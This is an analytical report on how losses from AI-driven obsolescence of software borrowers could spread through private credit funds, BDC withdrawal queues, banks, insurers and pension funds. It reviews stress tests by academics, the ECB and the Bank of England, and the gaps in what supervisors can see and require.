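| US telecom and cable, 2000–03 | Classified loans rose from 1.5% to 27% in two years | 17 cents on bonds soon after default, about 36 at WorldCom for those who waited | Bond market nearly closed for a few months, little lasting damage elsewhere | Banks held most of the loans and had many other borrowers, while software is a large part of many nonbank portfolios |
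| European high-yield bonds, 2002 | 40.5% in one year | Probably as low as for US telecom bonds | Hit holders of one small market | Many issuers had no profits, while most software borrowers do |
| US energy, 2002–03 | Classified loans rose from 1.9% to about 17% in two years | Depended on plants and pipelines that others could use | Separate cause, so it added to telecom losses | Software collateral is code and contracts, with few alternative users |
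| Oil producers, 2014–16 | More than 100 bankruptcies in two years | Improved as the oil price recovered | Mostly within energy | Obsolete software does not regain its price, and nobody quotes one |
| US newspapers, 2005–20 | Tribune failed within a year of its buyout | Senior lenders became owners after four years | Little outside media | The closest match on debt and lasting decline, but AI could work much faster |
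| US airlines | Not measured | Lower when likely buyers are bankrupt too | Spreads up to 1.3 points higher for rivals | Aircraft can move to another airline, and a failed software firm's customers may move to rivals |

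## How losses spread through funds to banks, insurers and pension funds

A loss on a software loan falls first on the fund that made the loan. The effect on the fund's lenders and investors depends on how much the fund owes, how quickly its investors can withdraw their money and whether it can sell its loans.

### One fund, step by step

A hypothetical semi-liquid BDC has $200 million of loans, funded by $100 million of debt and $100 million of investors' equity. It has lent $42 million to software firms, or 21% of the total, the average share for BDCs. Its managers mark these loans down by 30%, a severe cut that implies 47% of them will default if lenders recover 36 cents on the dollar. Investors then withdraw 5% of the fund's equity each quarter, and the fund borrows to pay them.

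| $ million | Assets | Debt | Equity | Assets ÷ debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 200 | 100 | 100 | 2.00 |
| After the markdown | 187.4 | 100 | 87.4 | 1.87 |
| After one quarter of withdrawals | 187.4 | 104.4 | 83.0 | 1.80 |
| After four quarters | 187.4 | 116.2 | 71.2 | 1.61 |
| After seven quarters | 187.4 | 126.4 | 61.0 | 1.48 |

Four quarters of withdrawals lower the asset coverage ratio (last column) about twice as much as the bad loans do. The withdrawals cause no losses, but they replace loss-absorbing equity with debt.

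US law requires a BDC to have assets worth at least twice its debt when it borrows more or pays a dividend. Since 2018, BDCs that meet certain conditions can use a minimum of 1.5 times instead, and most do, according to *Stress Testing Private Credit* (Chernenko and Scharfstein, 2025). The fund in the example is still above the minimum after a year, but it could not borrow to pay a seventh quarter of withdrawals.

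The law does not force a BDC below 1.5 to sell anything, but its bank may, because bank loan agreements set similar limits and often stricter ones. To get back to 1.5 by selling loans at their stated value and repaying debt, a fund has to sell

3 × debt − 2 × assets

Suppose the fund also marks down its other loans by 15% after the four quarters. Its assets fall to $163.7 million, its coverage drops to 1.41, and it has to sell about $21 million of loans. For each further dollar of losses, it has to sell another two dollars of loans.

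### Why investors try to leave first

Investors redeem their shares at NAV, which is largely the manager's estimate. Suppose the software loans in the example had lost 30% of their value but the managers had not marked them down. Investors who left during the year would receive 100 cents for shares worth at most 87.4 cents. Those who stayed would bear the difference, leaving their shares worth 84.5 cents. An investor who suspects that the valuation is out of date is therefore better off leaving than waiting.

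The 5% cap makes this transfer much smaller. Without it, if half the investors left at once at the old price, the remaining shares would be worth only 75 cents each.

*Private Credit Funds Are Working Precisely As Designed To*, from the US fund trade body ICI, goes further and argues that the cap on withdrawals removes any reward for moving first. When requests exceed the limit, the fund pays everyone who asked the same proportion of their request, and it avoids having to sell loans in a hurry. This is right about investors who ask in the same quarter. But the cap only spreads withdrawals over a longer period, and an investor who does not ask gets nothing out at the old price while others do, so investors still have a reason to ask. They also have a reason to ask for more than they want, as ICI acknowledges, because the fund will scale their requests down.

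There are signs that valuations lag, though nobody can observe by how much. Morningstar's *Ignoring Reality or Overreacting?* found that listed business development companies (BDCs) and semi-liquid funds had very different returns in 2025, even though they make similar kinds of loans. Some of that gap may exist because stock market investors were too pessimistic. In Australia, the auditor KPMG declined to sign the annual accounts of three listed vehicles run by Metrics Credit Partners, partly over the valuation of property investments, and Metrics froze withdrawals from some of its unlisted funds.

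Fang, Goldstein and Zeng (2026), in *The Fragility of Semi-Liquid Private Credit Funds*, tested whether these funds can meet repeated withdrawals of 5% a quarter and concluded that caps on withdrawals do not eliminate the danger of a run. Powell (2026), in *Semi-liquid private credit funds are facing their first real test*, gives the main figures, which come from the regulatory filings of 59 semi-liquid BDCs from 2024 to 2026. Cash averaged 5.6% of net assets, about enough to cover one quarter's withdrawals. Investment income added 2.8% a quarter, but the funds must pay out at least 90% of it as dividends to keep their tax status. Loans due within the next quarter came to less than 0.5%.

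So the funds had to find the money elsewhere. When investors withdrew 1% of a fund's net assets, the fund sold unrated loans worth about 0.9% of net assets and more liquid loans worth 0.3%, and took on new debt worth 1.3%. These estimates add up to more than the outflow, so they don't show how a fund raised each dollar. The funds also paid late, and at the end of a quarter they still owed departing investors about 69 cents of each dollar of withdrawals they had accepted. New investment tended to fall when withdrawals rose.

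After worries about software borrowers emerged around the second quarter of 2025, funds with above-average software exposure lost about 2.7% of net assets a quarter relative to other funds. The gap was larger at funds that had more debt, paid more to borrow, held fewer liquid assets or had more inflated valuations. Borrowing to pay departing investors relieves the pressure for a quarter, but it leaves the fund with more debt and gives the remaining investors more reason to leave.

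Powell also reports some fair objections to the study. The sample is short and includes only one shock, and when it ended, total withdrawals from the funds had not yet exceeded new money. The study counts loans by their contractual maturity, but companies often refinance early, which gives funds cash sooner. Early refinancing would help less in a software shock, because the companies that most worried investors would be the least able to refinance.

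### The withdrawal queues of 2026

In the first quarter of 2026, investors asked to withdraw $3.8 billion, or 7.9% of net assets, from Blackstone's flagship private credit fund, the largest of its kind. When requests rose again in the second quarter, the fund capped withdrawals (BNN Bloomberg, *Blackstone private credit fund caps withdrawals as redemption requests surge*, 2026). It was still restricting them in September (Kelly, *Blackstone private credit fund continues to restrict investors selling shares*, 2026). The pressure was widespread enough that the Congressional Research Service briefed the US Congress on it in April, in *Private Credit Funds Redemption Restrictions* (2026).

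Blue Owl had longer queues. In the first quarter, investors in its main fund, Blue Owl Credit Income, asked to withdraw 21.9% of the shares. Requests fell to 18.8% in the second quarter and 16.8% in the third, according to KSL's *Private credit roundup*, a Reuters report from October. Blue Owl said most of the latest requests came from investors asking again for money they had not received earlier. If the fund buys back 5% of its shares a quarter and nobody else joins the queue, clearing it will take about a year.

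At Blue Owl Technology Income, which focuses on technology companies, redemption requests rose slightly, from 38.1% of shares to 39%. Under a 5% quarterly cap, an investor who asked for everything back would get about 13% of it in a quarter, and clearing the queue would take nearly two and a half years. Requests this large probably overstate how much investors want to withdraw, but they are still far higher than at Goldman Sachs's private credit fund, where requests fell from 3.2% to 2%.

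The loans in Blue Owl's technology funds did not look bad at the time. At Blue Owl Technology Finance, a sister fund, software loans on which the fund had stopped counting interest made up 0.1% of the portfolio by current value and 0.6% by original cost. (The gap implies that the managers valued these loans at about a sixth of what they had lent, which is some evidence that recoveries on failed software loans will be low.) Investors were therefore leaving because they expected future losses.

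Redemption requests have since fallen at several large funds, including BlackRock's main fund in the third quarter, according to KSL's *BlackRock private credit fund redemption requests ease in third quarter*, and Blackstone's in the fourth, according to 中金在线's *黑石旗下750亿美元私人信用基金赎回请求回落 新份额销售依然滞后* (2026). But sales of new shares in Blackstone's fund remain weak, according to the same 中金在线 article. Alex Blostein, an analyst at Goldman Sachs, expects withdrawals from retail funds to exceed new money throughout 2026 and probably 2027, according to Markets Media's *Retail outflows in private credit funds to last until 2027*.

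A similar queue in property funds lasted longer. Withdrawals at Starwood Real Estate Income Trust, which has much the same structure, picked up in the second half of 2022, and requests peaked at 80% in the second quarter of 2024. A supervisor testing semi-liquid funds should probably assume two years of maximum withdrawals instead of one.

CEPS, a Brussels research institute, argues in *Private credit's problem isn't illiquidity* (2026) that such limits are not a fault in themselves. It is more worried about funds that promise too much access, value their loans optimistically or rely on continued inflows of new money. A stress test can check for all of these by comparing a fund's stated values with an outside estimate and setting its new sales to zero.

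### A simulated crisis for 104 funds

Chernenko and Scharfstein ran the most detailed test of private credit funds so far. They simulated ten quarters of severe stress 1,000 times for 104 BDCs that held 91% of all BDC assets at the end of 2024. This is a different group from the 104 heavily indebted private funds that Berg and Lee found.

Share prices follow the Federal Reserve's severe scenario from 2023. The default rate among borrowers rises to 16.6%, based on defaults among weakly rated companies in 2009. The extra yield that investors demand on the loans rises by ten percentage points. Lenders recover 60% of a defaulted loan after six quarters. Semi-liquid business development companies (BDCs) pay out 5% a quarter for the first year. A fund that drops below its coverage limit has to sell loans.

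The median fund's assets fall by about 36% in the first year, and its coverage drops from 1.99 to 1.53. Of the 104 funds, 56 hit their limit at some point. Investors in the median fund lose 55% of their equity in a year and are still down 31% after two. Over two years, the median fund also gives up 13.7% of its original assets by selling loans, using up cash and repaying its own debt instead of lending again. Chernenko and Scharfstein call this deleveraging, and loan sales account for about 60% of it.

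The table shows total deleveraging after two years for each type of BDC, as a share of original assets, when the test is rerun under other assumptions. Fixed-life BDCs, which return investors' money only as the loans are repaid, most closely resemble ordinary private credit funds.

| | Semi-liquid | Fixed-life | Listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of BDCs | 36 | 33 | 35 |
| Median debt as a share of assets | 43% | 46% | 53% |
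| Main scenario | 13.2% | 10.3% | 18.0% |
| Borrowers also draw half of their unused credit | 20.8% | 14.1% | 25.3% |
| Loan yields rise half as much | 8.6% | 7.3% | 10.3% |
| BDCs cannot sell loans | 5.9% | 8.9% | 10.1% |
| Highest share below the limit if BDCs cannot sell | 45% | 18% | 57% |

Differences in deleveraging between funds depend more on their debt than on the loans they hold. A fund's initial coverage ratio alone accounts for about 56% of the variation, while fund type and portfolio risk account for about 20%. Semi-liquid funds shed 9 to 13 percentage points more of their assets than other types with similar debt and portfolio risk, because they have to pay withdrawals.

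In the simulation, if funds cannot sell, about half of the listed and semi-liquid funds break the terms of their bank loans. The banks charge them two percentage points more interest and wait. Loan values recover after the first year, nearly all the funds meet those terms again, and the banks lose nothing.

This test is much harsher than a software shock to an ordinary BDC. The fund in the worked example loses 6.3% of its assets when its software loans are marked down by 30%, compared with a 36% loss in this test. A fund could lose 36% on software alone if, for example, software loans made up 60% of its assets and lost 60% of their value.

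But some of the assumptions are too optimistic for a fund like that. A 60% recovery is well above the recent 36 cents on the dollar for leveraged loans. The banks get their money back because loan values recover, but the loans of obsolete borrowers would not recover. Suppose a fund with $200 million of software loans and $100 million of debt marks its loans down by 30%, and their value then falls 10% a year. If the fund uses none of its income to repay debt, the loans are worth less than the debt after four years. A bank that waited would have been better off demanding repayment early, even though that would have forced the fund to sell.

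The simulation also ties each industry's default rate to the economy-wide default rate, as the Federal Reserve's models do. The sensitivity, which Chernenko and Scharfstein call a default beta, is 3.59 for advertising, printing and publishing and only 0.01 for insurance. If the simulation classed an insurance broker under insurance, the broker's expected default risk would barely change in any scenario. A supervisor could keep the rest of the model and replace the betas with defaults calculated from borrowers' revenue.

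### How one fund's losses reach another

Losses spread most simply when several lenders share a borrower, whose failure hits them all at once without anyone selling anything. If one lender marks down its loan, auditors also have a reason to question the other lenders' valuations.

Forced sales can spread losses to funds that have no software loans at all. Greenwood, Landier and Thesmar set out the standard model of this in 2015, for banks. It assumes that an institution that loses money sells assets and repays debt until its ratio of debt to equity is back where it started. It then has to sell

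Sales = assets × (debt ÷ equity) × share of assets lost

The sales push down prices, and everyone who holds the same assets loses money:

Fall in price = price impact × sales

Other fund's loss = its holdings × fall in price

Suppose two funds each have $200 million of loans and $100 million of debt. The first has lent half its money to software firms and half to dental chains. The second has lent $150 million to dental chains and nothing to software firms. If the software loans lose 30%, the first fund loses $30 million, or 15% of its assets, and must sell another $30 million of loans to repay debt and restore its debt-to-equity ratio of 1. If half of the loans it sells are dental loans, and each $1 million sold lowers their price by 0.2%, the price falls by 3% and the second fund loses $4.5 million. The second fund then has to sell $4.5 million of its own loans to restore its ratio, which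 lowers prices again. Each round in this example is smaller than the last, so the process fades, but it would take longer with more debt or a larger price impact.

The result depends heavily on how funds are assumed to behave. After its loss, the first fund has coverage of 1.7, so a BDC that only had to stay above 1.5 would sell nothing. Chernenko and Scharfstein use the legal limit, which makes forced sales rarer. Their test also leaves out the later rounds, because it assumes one path for loan yields that already includes the effect of hurried selling.

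Nobody knows how much selling private loans would lower their prices, because they hardly trade. Chernenko and Scharfstein recount that JPMorgan offered more than 90 cents on the dollar for a loan to Pluralsight, a troubled educational software company, when some of its lenders valued the loan at 50 cents. The lenders still refused to sell. Some contracts forbid sales, confidentiality agreements keep outsiders from seeing the borrower's accounts, and managers want companies to see them as long-term partners.

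A manager may also avoid selling because a sale at a low price can make the fund look weaker. After four quarters of withdrawals, the fund in the worked example has coverage of 1.61 and holds software loans with a stated value of $29.4 million. If it sold a tenth of these loans at 20% below stated value, it could repay $2.4 million of debt. But if its auditor then required the same discount on the rest, its coverage would fall to 1.57.

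Funds that need cash tend to sell whatever they can, including syndicated loans, which make up a small part of most semi-liquid BDCs' portfolios. CLOs and loan mutual funds hold the same kind of loans, so falling prices would affect them first. Forced sales are probably a bigger danger in the syndicated loan market than in private loans, where most losses would spread through shared borrowers and falling valuations.

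### Banks

Banks that lend to private credit funds are well protected against losses on the loans. After the markdown and a year of withdrawals, the fund in the worked example owes $116.2 million and has assets of $187.4 million, so the assets would have to lose another 38% before any creditor lost money. A typical BDC owes about half its debt to banks and half to bondholders, who are often insurers and mutual funds. If the example fund's debt is split the same way and the banks have a first claim on all the assets, they would lose money only after the assets fell 69% from $187.4 million.

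Liquidity is a more immediate problem. BDCs promise their borrowers further credit worth about 13% of the BDCs' assets, and a software firm that is losing customers will want to draw on it. If the example fund's borrowers drew half of that credit, the fund would have to borrow almost $13 million from its bank, and its coverage would fall from 1.61 to 1.55. Other funds would be borrowing from their banks at the same time, while some software firms drew on credit lines from the same banks.

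US bank holding companies increased their commitments to private credit vehicles from about $8 billion in 2013 to $95 billion in late 2024, according to *Private Credit Markets* (2026), a research survey. Based on Berg and Lee's larger figures, about $49 billion is undrawn. Large banks could fund that amount if the vehicles drew it all, although they might lend less to other customers for a while.

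Banks also influence how far the losses spread. If they waive the limits, funds sell less, but if they insist on repayment, funds have to sell loans or stop lending. Banks waived the limits in the financial crisis. Allied Capital and American Capital, two of the five largest BDCs at the time, spent several quarters below the legal minimum asset coverage ratio, which was then 2.0, and banks lost nothing on their loans to either. Both had risky portfolios, but much of what they owned regained value when the economy recovered.

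### Insurers and pension funds

Insurers hold stakes in private credit funds, bonds issued by those funds, CLO debt and loans bought directly. They often rely on private ratings, which a rating agency gives to investors but does not publish. The rating determines how much capital the insurer needs. Suppose the rules require $1.50 of capital for every $100 of medium-grade loans and $9.50 for every $100 of weak ones. An insurer with $1 billion of software loans would need $15 million of capital if the agency rated them medium-grade, and $95 million after a downgrade, even if every borrower was still paying. Insurers might all try to sell such loans at the same time. Because the ratings are private, outsiders cannot tell in advance how many loans are close to a downgrade.

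Some insurers also have close ties to the managers that make the loans. Insurers owned by private equity firms in the United States held over $700 billion of investments at the end of 2024, according to the ECB. In the EU, private equity firms bought 37 insurers with around €270 billion of assets between 2014 and 2024. When a manager owns an insurer, the insurer may have lent to the same software firms as the manager's funds, often based on the same valuation. Bad news about a fund could then make policyholders nervous about the insurer.

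Most policyholders can't withdraw quickly, and many pay a charge if they withdraw early, so insurers have more time than semi-liquid funds. But *Private Credit Markets* warns that if enough policyholders withdrew, or if regulators required insurers to use market prices, insurers might have to sell private loans at distressed prices.

Pension funds are under less pressure still, because members generally can't take their money out before retirement. But they have promised money to private credit funds. A little under a third of the BDCs active at the end of 2024 could call on such promises, and the median amount was 27% of the BDC's assets. Calling all of it would cut deleveraging at fixed-life BDCs from 10.3% to 6.7%, according to Chernenko and Scharfstein. Pension funds and other investors would have to provide the cash, and might sell shares at low prices to raise it. A stress test that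 counts this money as support for the funds should also count it as a cash outflow for the investors.

### The ECB's simulation

Published with the ECB's May review, Cera, Dieckelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Stress in global private credit markets*, simulated a severe shock to private credit and traced the losses to euro area banks, insurers and pension funds. The shock builds up in three stages:

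| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% of private credit defaults and lenders lose half of each defaulted loan. For software borrowers, 30% defaults and lenders lose 80%. |
| 2 | The software rates also apply to leveraged loans and high-yield bonds. |
| 3 | Investors panic. Share prices fall by 30%, and high-yield bonds lose 25% of their value. |

After all three stages, pension funds lose 5–6% of their total assets and insurers around 4%, according to Asia Business Daily's *ECB*. Banks lose at most 1.3% of their equity.

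Private credit itself causes very little of these losses. The ECB's assumptions imply a loss of 24% on software loans and 5% on other private credit. If software is a fifth of private credit, the average loss is 8.8%, and software accounts for more than half of it. But private credit makes up only 2.3% of insurers' assets and 1.4% of pension funds', so the direct loss is about 0.2% of total assets for insurers and 0.1% for pension funds. Cera and colleagues confirm that the third stage has by far the largest effect. Banks lose little in all three stages, because funds repay them first and they lend little to private credit.

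The headline losses therefore come mostly from a 30% fall in share prices, which may not happen if AI makes software obsolete while the economy grows. If an investor held a tenth of its shares in software, and those fell by 50% while nothing else changed, it would lose 5% on shares instead of 30%. Pension funds' total losses might then be closer to 1% of assets than to 5–6%. But a market panic over private credit is possible even in a healthy economy, because investors can't see which institutions hold the bad loans.

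The exposures are also concentrated in a few large banks and insurers, but the published results don't show losses for individual institutions. The exercise covers only the euro area, where insurers and pension funds are less exposed to private credit than many American ones. Under the same assumptions, an insurer with 20% of its assets in private credit would directly lose about 1.8% of its assets, which is large relative to a typical life insurer's capital. A supervisor should rerun the first stage for each of the most exposed institutions before relying on the total.

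### Lending to healthy companies

A fund close to its limit also stops lending to companies that have nothing to do with software. Chernenko and Scharfstein assume that a BDC with a minimum coverage of 1.5 starts using its spare cash to repay debt well before it reaches that limit, and uses all of it once coverage falls to 1.65. They found support for this in BDCs' behavior between 2010 and 2025. At 1.61, the fund in the worked example would still be within the law but would already have stopped making new loans, so a dental chain whose loan was about to mature would have to find another lender.

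In the main scenario, the 104 business development companies (BDCs) shed about $58 billion of assets in two years. Around $33 billion of that comes from selling existing loans, which stay in place for the borrowers under a new owner. About $11 billion is money the BDCs would otherwise have lent again, and the rest is cash they held in reserve. Lending falls by more than $11 billion in total, because the buyers of the $33 billion of loans have less money for new ones.

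Evidence from the financial crisis suggests that business development companies (BDCs) come under pressure to cut debt in a downturn, but that stronger ones can offset part of the effect. Twenty BDCs with at least $100 million of assets cut their combined debt from $12.3 billion in the third quarter of 2008 to $6.6 billion by the end of 2010. But BDCs that entered the crisis with little debt increased their investments, and the better-capitalised Ares Capital took over Allied Capital.

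Funds with spare money could play the same role for healthy companies today. In the third quarter of 2025, private credit funds worldwide had about €508 billion that investors had promised but the funds had not yet invested, Cera and colleagues report. Blostein expects managers to invest such money on terms more favourable to the funds as competition eases. So a dental chain would probably find a loan, but at a higher price and after some delay. Smaller companies would find it harder to borrow, since they often depend on one or two lenders who know them. Software firms may get none of the new money.

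### Do funds absorb losses better than banks?

A bank typically funds every $100 of loans with around $10 of its own capital and $90 of deposits and other debt, so a 10% loss wipes out its shareholders. Private credit funds usually owe far less. *Private Credit, Balance Sheets and Financial Stability* (Matvos, Piskorski and Seru, 2026) examines the capital and funding of about 1,300 funds, and the ECB cites it for average leverage of around 30% in the United States. Investors' own money therefore covers at least 70% of the assets, whether the 30% is measured against assets or equity. If a bank and such a fund both lent only to software firms and lost 24%, as in the ECB's scenario, the bank would lose more than twice its capital, while the fund's investors would lose about a third of their money and its creditors nothing.

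Most of these funds also have a fixed life, and their investors have agreed to wait until the loans are repaid. Those investors can't start a run, so the funds need not sell into a falling market. In Chernenko and Scharfstein's test, these funds shed the fewest assets. Cera and colleagues compare private credit with US subprime mortgages before the financial crisis. Private credit was about $1.4 trillion at the end of 2024, or 4.7% of the US economy, while subprime lending was about $1.5 trillion in 2006, or 10.9%. Banks and other investors had also financed much of the subprime market with short-term debt.

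This is a good argument for moving risky loans out of banks, and it probably holds for most private credit, but not all of it. The heavily indebted private funds in Berg and Lee's data are closer to banks than to typical funds. Semi-liquid funds let investors withdraw their money, though slowly, and Powell reports that these funds grew from about $10 billion in 2019 to more than $300 billion by 2025.

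Averages for funds also leave out debt elsewhere in the chain. The software firm in the previous sections owes 43% of its value. Suppose the fund finances half of its loan to the firm with debt, and an insurer buys a stake in the fund with nine dollars of policyholders' money for each dollar of its own. A fall in the firm's value then passes through three layers of borrowing. If the fund loses 20% of its assets, its equity falls by 40%, and an insurer with 5% of its assets in such funds loses 2% of its assets, or a fifth of its capital.

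## What supervisors can see and what they can require

To trace a loss from a software firm through a fund to an insurer, a supervisor needs the firm's accounts, the terms of its loan, the fund's debts, the insurer's stake in the fund and the banks' credit lines to the fund. Each of these records exists, but no authority in the United States, Britain or the EU has all of them. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England, supervises banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises fund managers.

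| What the test needs | United States | Britain | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers' accounts | Lenders, and the Federal Reserve for companies that borrow from the largest banks | Lenders, and a public register that runs months late | Lenders, and public registers that run months late |
| Loan terms | Public for BDCs, otherwise lenders only | Lenders only | The ECB's register for bank loans, otherwise lenders only |
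| Funds' debts | Public for BDCs, confidential SEC reports for private funds | Managers' reports to the FCA | Managers' reports to national authorities |
| Investors' stakes | State regulators for insurers, public reports for many pension funds | The PRA for insurers, the Pensions Regulator for pension funds | National supervisors |
| Banks' credit lines to funds | The Federal Reserve for the largest banks | The PRA | The ECB and national central banks |

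### The reports that exist in late 2026

Private companies in the United States don't publish accounts. British ones do, but they have nine months after their financial year ends to file them. If a British software firm lost a fifth of its customers in January 2027, its accounts for that year might not appear until September 2028, when its loan could already be due.

BDCs' loan lists give each loan's interest rate, maturity, cost and stated value, but not the borrower's revenue, EBITDA or total debt. A supervisor can therefore use them to work out who holds a loan, but not whether the borrower can pay.

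Form PF, the SEC's confidential reporting form for private funds, classifies private credit funds inconsistently. According to *Form PF Amendments Signal Slimmer Private Fund Reporting* (Ponchione, Paul and Han), a fund can count as a hedge fund if its documents merely allow it to borrow more than half its net asset value. Some private credit funds therefore report as hedge funds and others as private equity funds, and the two groups answer different questions, sometimes by different deadlines.

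In April the SEC (2026) and the US derivatives regulator proposed raising the reporting threshold from $150 million to $1 billion of private fund assets. Almost half of the advisers would stop reporting, but the form would still cover over 90% of assets. However, a small group of risky funds might drop out. The 104 heavily indebted funds in Berg and Lee's data average just under $1 billion of assets, so an adviser that ran only one of them could fall below the threshold.

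The proposal would also add a way to identify funds that are active in private credit. The regulators asked whether they should add a separate private credit section, with data on funds' debt, their lenders, loan maturities, credit quality and investors' withdrawal rights. That section would provide most of the data needed to stress test the funds. The proposal would also let advisers estimate what a fund owns through other funds, instead of following set rules for looking through them. This could make layered borrowing harder to trace.

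None of this is in force. Regulators have also delayed an earlier set of changes, adopted in 2024, until July 2027, and advisers can use the old form until then, according to Morrison Foerster's *Form PF Amendments Compliance Date Extension* (2026).

Supervisors have better data on banks. The largest US banks give the Federal Reserve details of each corporate loan of $1 million or more, including the borrower's sales and earnings and the bank's own estimate of its probability of default. Since the end of 2024, US banks with at least $10 billion of assets have published their loans to nonbanks in five categories, but private credit funds share a category with other business lenders. US bank loans to nonbanks totaled nearly $2 trillion early this year, according to *Private credit is sickly*, a column by Paul J. Davies of Bloomberg reprinted in The Star. The $74 billion that Berg and Lee traced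 to private credit is less than 4% of that, so supervisors can infer little about private credit from growth in the total.

Estimates of European banks' private credit exposure are hard to compare. Walker (2026), in *European banks disclose €120bn of private credit exposure*, noted that reporting gaps hampered comparison between banks. An ECB estimate for euro area banks is only €62.5 billion, partly because the €120 billion figure includes British banks such as Barclays. In a March letter, Bailey (2026), the governor of the Bank of England, put UK banks' exposure at £173 billion, but that figure also includes exposure to private equity funds and to highly indebted companies that private equity firms own.

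The euro area's AnaCredit register covers only lending by banks. If a bank lends to a fund that lends to a German software firm, the register shows the bank's loan to the fund but not the fund's loan to the firm. Neither the United States nor Britain has a register like it. US supervisors' yearly review of large shared loans covers only those in which regulated banks take part.

US insurers list their bonds, loans and fund stakes one by one in annual statements to state regulators, and most of this information is public. For a fund stake, the filing lists the fund but not its borrowers. If an insurer passes some of its business to a reinsurer in Bermuda, the assets backing that business may also disappear from the US filing. Insurers in Britain and the EU report their assets in similar detail, but confidentially.

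The EU has gone furthest with rules for the funds themselves. Its revised directive on fund managers, which member states had to apply from April 2026, limits borrowing by funds that mainly make loans. A closed-ended fund may have assets of up to three times its net assets, and an open-ended one up to 1.75 times. Older funds have until 2029 to comply, and more detailed reporting starts in April 2027. EU managers must already run stress tests and report the results, but each can choose its own scenario, so the results can't be added up.

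### Data that no authority collects

The biggest gap in supervisors' data is in the figures an obsolescence test starts with. The test requires data on how much revenue each borrower keeps from existing customers, when those customers' contracts expire and how much cash the borrower has. Lenders usually have these figures, but no authority collects them routinely.

The ten largest BDC lenders hold more than half of BDC software loans, so a supervisor could get most of the data it needs by asking about ten managers for half a dozen numbers on each software borrower.

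The Bank of England has shown that supervisors can get data on private markets from fund managers. For its system-wide exploratory scenario, managers supplied data on about 180 private credit funds and 85 private equity funds, and on the British companies they finance. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report July 2026* (2026) used the data to report, for example, that around 60% of the companies with private credit had EBITDA below £50 million. But the managers supplied the data for a single exercise, and it will go out of date unless somebody repeats the request.

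Much of what central banks know about nonbanks comes from records of trades. The Bank of England can estimate how much hedge funds borrow by combining reports on derivatives with reports on short-term loans backed by bonds or shares. Private loans rarely trade, so central banks can learn little about private credit from these records.

Bailey's letter responded to *Unknown unknowns*, a January report on private markets by a House of Lords committee. The committee had found no conclusive evidence on whether private markets endangered the whole financial system. Bailey agreed that the evidence was insufficient and attributed this partly to significant data gaps. He also saw a strong case for Britain to build fuller statistics on who lends to whom, like those in the United States, though only over the medium term.

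He also said the Bank must balance new data requests against the British government's target of cutting the administrative cost of regulation by 25% by the end of this parliament. The SEC's April proposal is also meant to cut costs. Regulators in both countries are therefore trying to learn more about private credit while asking firms for less paperwork.

### Data that one authority has and another needs

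Other agencies already have some of the information that a supervisor lacks. In the United States, the SEC has the reports on private funds, the Federal Reserve has data on bank loans, and state regulators have data on insurers' holdings. Berg and Lee combined the first two sources, which let them estimate how much the funds owe and how much the largest banks have lent them.

Matching records is difficult because a borrower can appear as "Acme Software" in one filing and under the name of a holding company in another. Berg and Lee probably undercounted bank loans to BDCs for this reason. Requiring every lender to use the same identification number for a borrower would solve much of the problem. Such numbers exist, but many private companies don't have one.

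Cross-border lending is also harder for supervisors to track. A New York manager may run a Luxembourg fund that lends to a company in Manchester, using money from an insurer whose reinsurer is in Bermuda. The Bank of England describes data on nonbanks as fragmented, with reporting rules that differ in what they cover and how they group the figures. It has set up a taskforce with the FCA to make reports on transactions more consistent.

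International bodies are mostly still planning. The FSB, which Bailey chairs, proposed in May that its members map the private credit system, study its links with other nonbanks, discuss how to monitor the risks and deal with the data problems. In 2025 it recommended policy measures for debt at nonbanks generally. Its recommendations aren't binding, so each country decides what to adopt. The three EU authorities for banks, insurers and markets named private credit as a key vulnerability this autumn, according to the European Banking Authority's *ESAs call for vigilance over external dependencies* (2026).

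### No power to compel: the SWES

A supervisor with perfect data might still be unable to make a fund take part in a test. The Bank of England cannot compel firms to join the SWES because it does not regulate private equity or investment funds, according to Private Equity Insights' *BoE targets resilience of $16tn private markets*. British law lets the PRA demand information from fund managers when it matters for financial stability, but demanding records is different from making a firm model a five-year downturn and report what it would do. Many of the managers also have their headquarters abroad.

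Firms joined voluntarily, and most of the well-known ones did. The Bank of England's April list includes Apollo, Ares, Blackstone, KKR and Hg, a private equity firm that mainly buys software companies. Blue Owl and Golub are absent, perhaps because the exercise is about lending to British companies, but Blue Owl's technology fund has one of the longest withdrawal queues anywhere. On average, only about 20% of the assets in the funds that the managers reported on are British.

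The Bank has also said that the SWES does not test the resilience of individual firms. It will publish results for the whole system, and for sectors where possible, but not for individual firms. Suppose 180 funds of equal size take part, 175 of them lose 10% of their assets and the other five lose everything. The average loss is 12.5%, and a reader who saw only that figure would not know that five funds had been wiped out. The Bank could show this without naming any firm by publishing the spread of losses as well as the average, as it did for the size of the borrowers.

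A good argument for running the exercise this way is that a firm that expects neither a public grade nor a capital charge has less reason to hide bad news. The Bank can also ask open questions about behaviour that would be hard to write into a rule. But managers want regulators to think they would support their borrowers, and they can easily report that their funds would extend every loan and sell nothing. The Bank could compare the answers with what funds did in 2026, when semi-liquid US funds sold loans and borrowed to pay departing investors.

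The Lords committee recommended that the government keep the Bank's powers under review, depending on how the SWES turns out. Bailey's reply did not ask for new powers. City AM's *Bank of England rebuffs calls to speed up 'shadow banking' stress test* reported that he also declined to speed up the exercise. Waiting for the result is reasonable. However, a smooth exercise would be weak evidence that the Bank needs no further powers, because the firms that volunteered may be more cooperative than those that didn't.

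No US regulator has tried an exercise like the SWES. Davies argues that such an exercise would be even more valuable there than in Britain because nonbanks matter more in the US. A council of financial regulators can place a nonbank under the Federal Reserve's supervision, which includes stress tests, but it lifted the last such designation in 2018. A law passed that year also appears to let the SEC require companies it regulates to analyse their finances under adverse conditions, a power that might cover large BDCs. The SEC could start with the BDCs, which already disclose their loans publicly.

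### What fund managers object to

Fund managers have mostly supported the SWES in public while warning about its severity, its cost and how people will interpret the results. Michael Moore, chief executive of the trade body UK Private Capital, thinks the scenario looks more severe than the financial crisis. He wants the Bank to present its conclusions alongside a comparable analysis of other parts of the financial system, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *BoE faces balancing act over "severe" private credit stress test*. The Bank considers the severity broadly consistent with that of its other stress tests.

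The request for a comparison is fair, because a typical private credit fund could still repay its creditors after a loss that would make a bank insolvent. A headline loss rate alone would mislead. The Bank could also report how much of each loss falls on investors who accepted the risk and how much reaches creditors, banks and policyholders.

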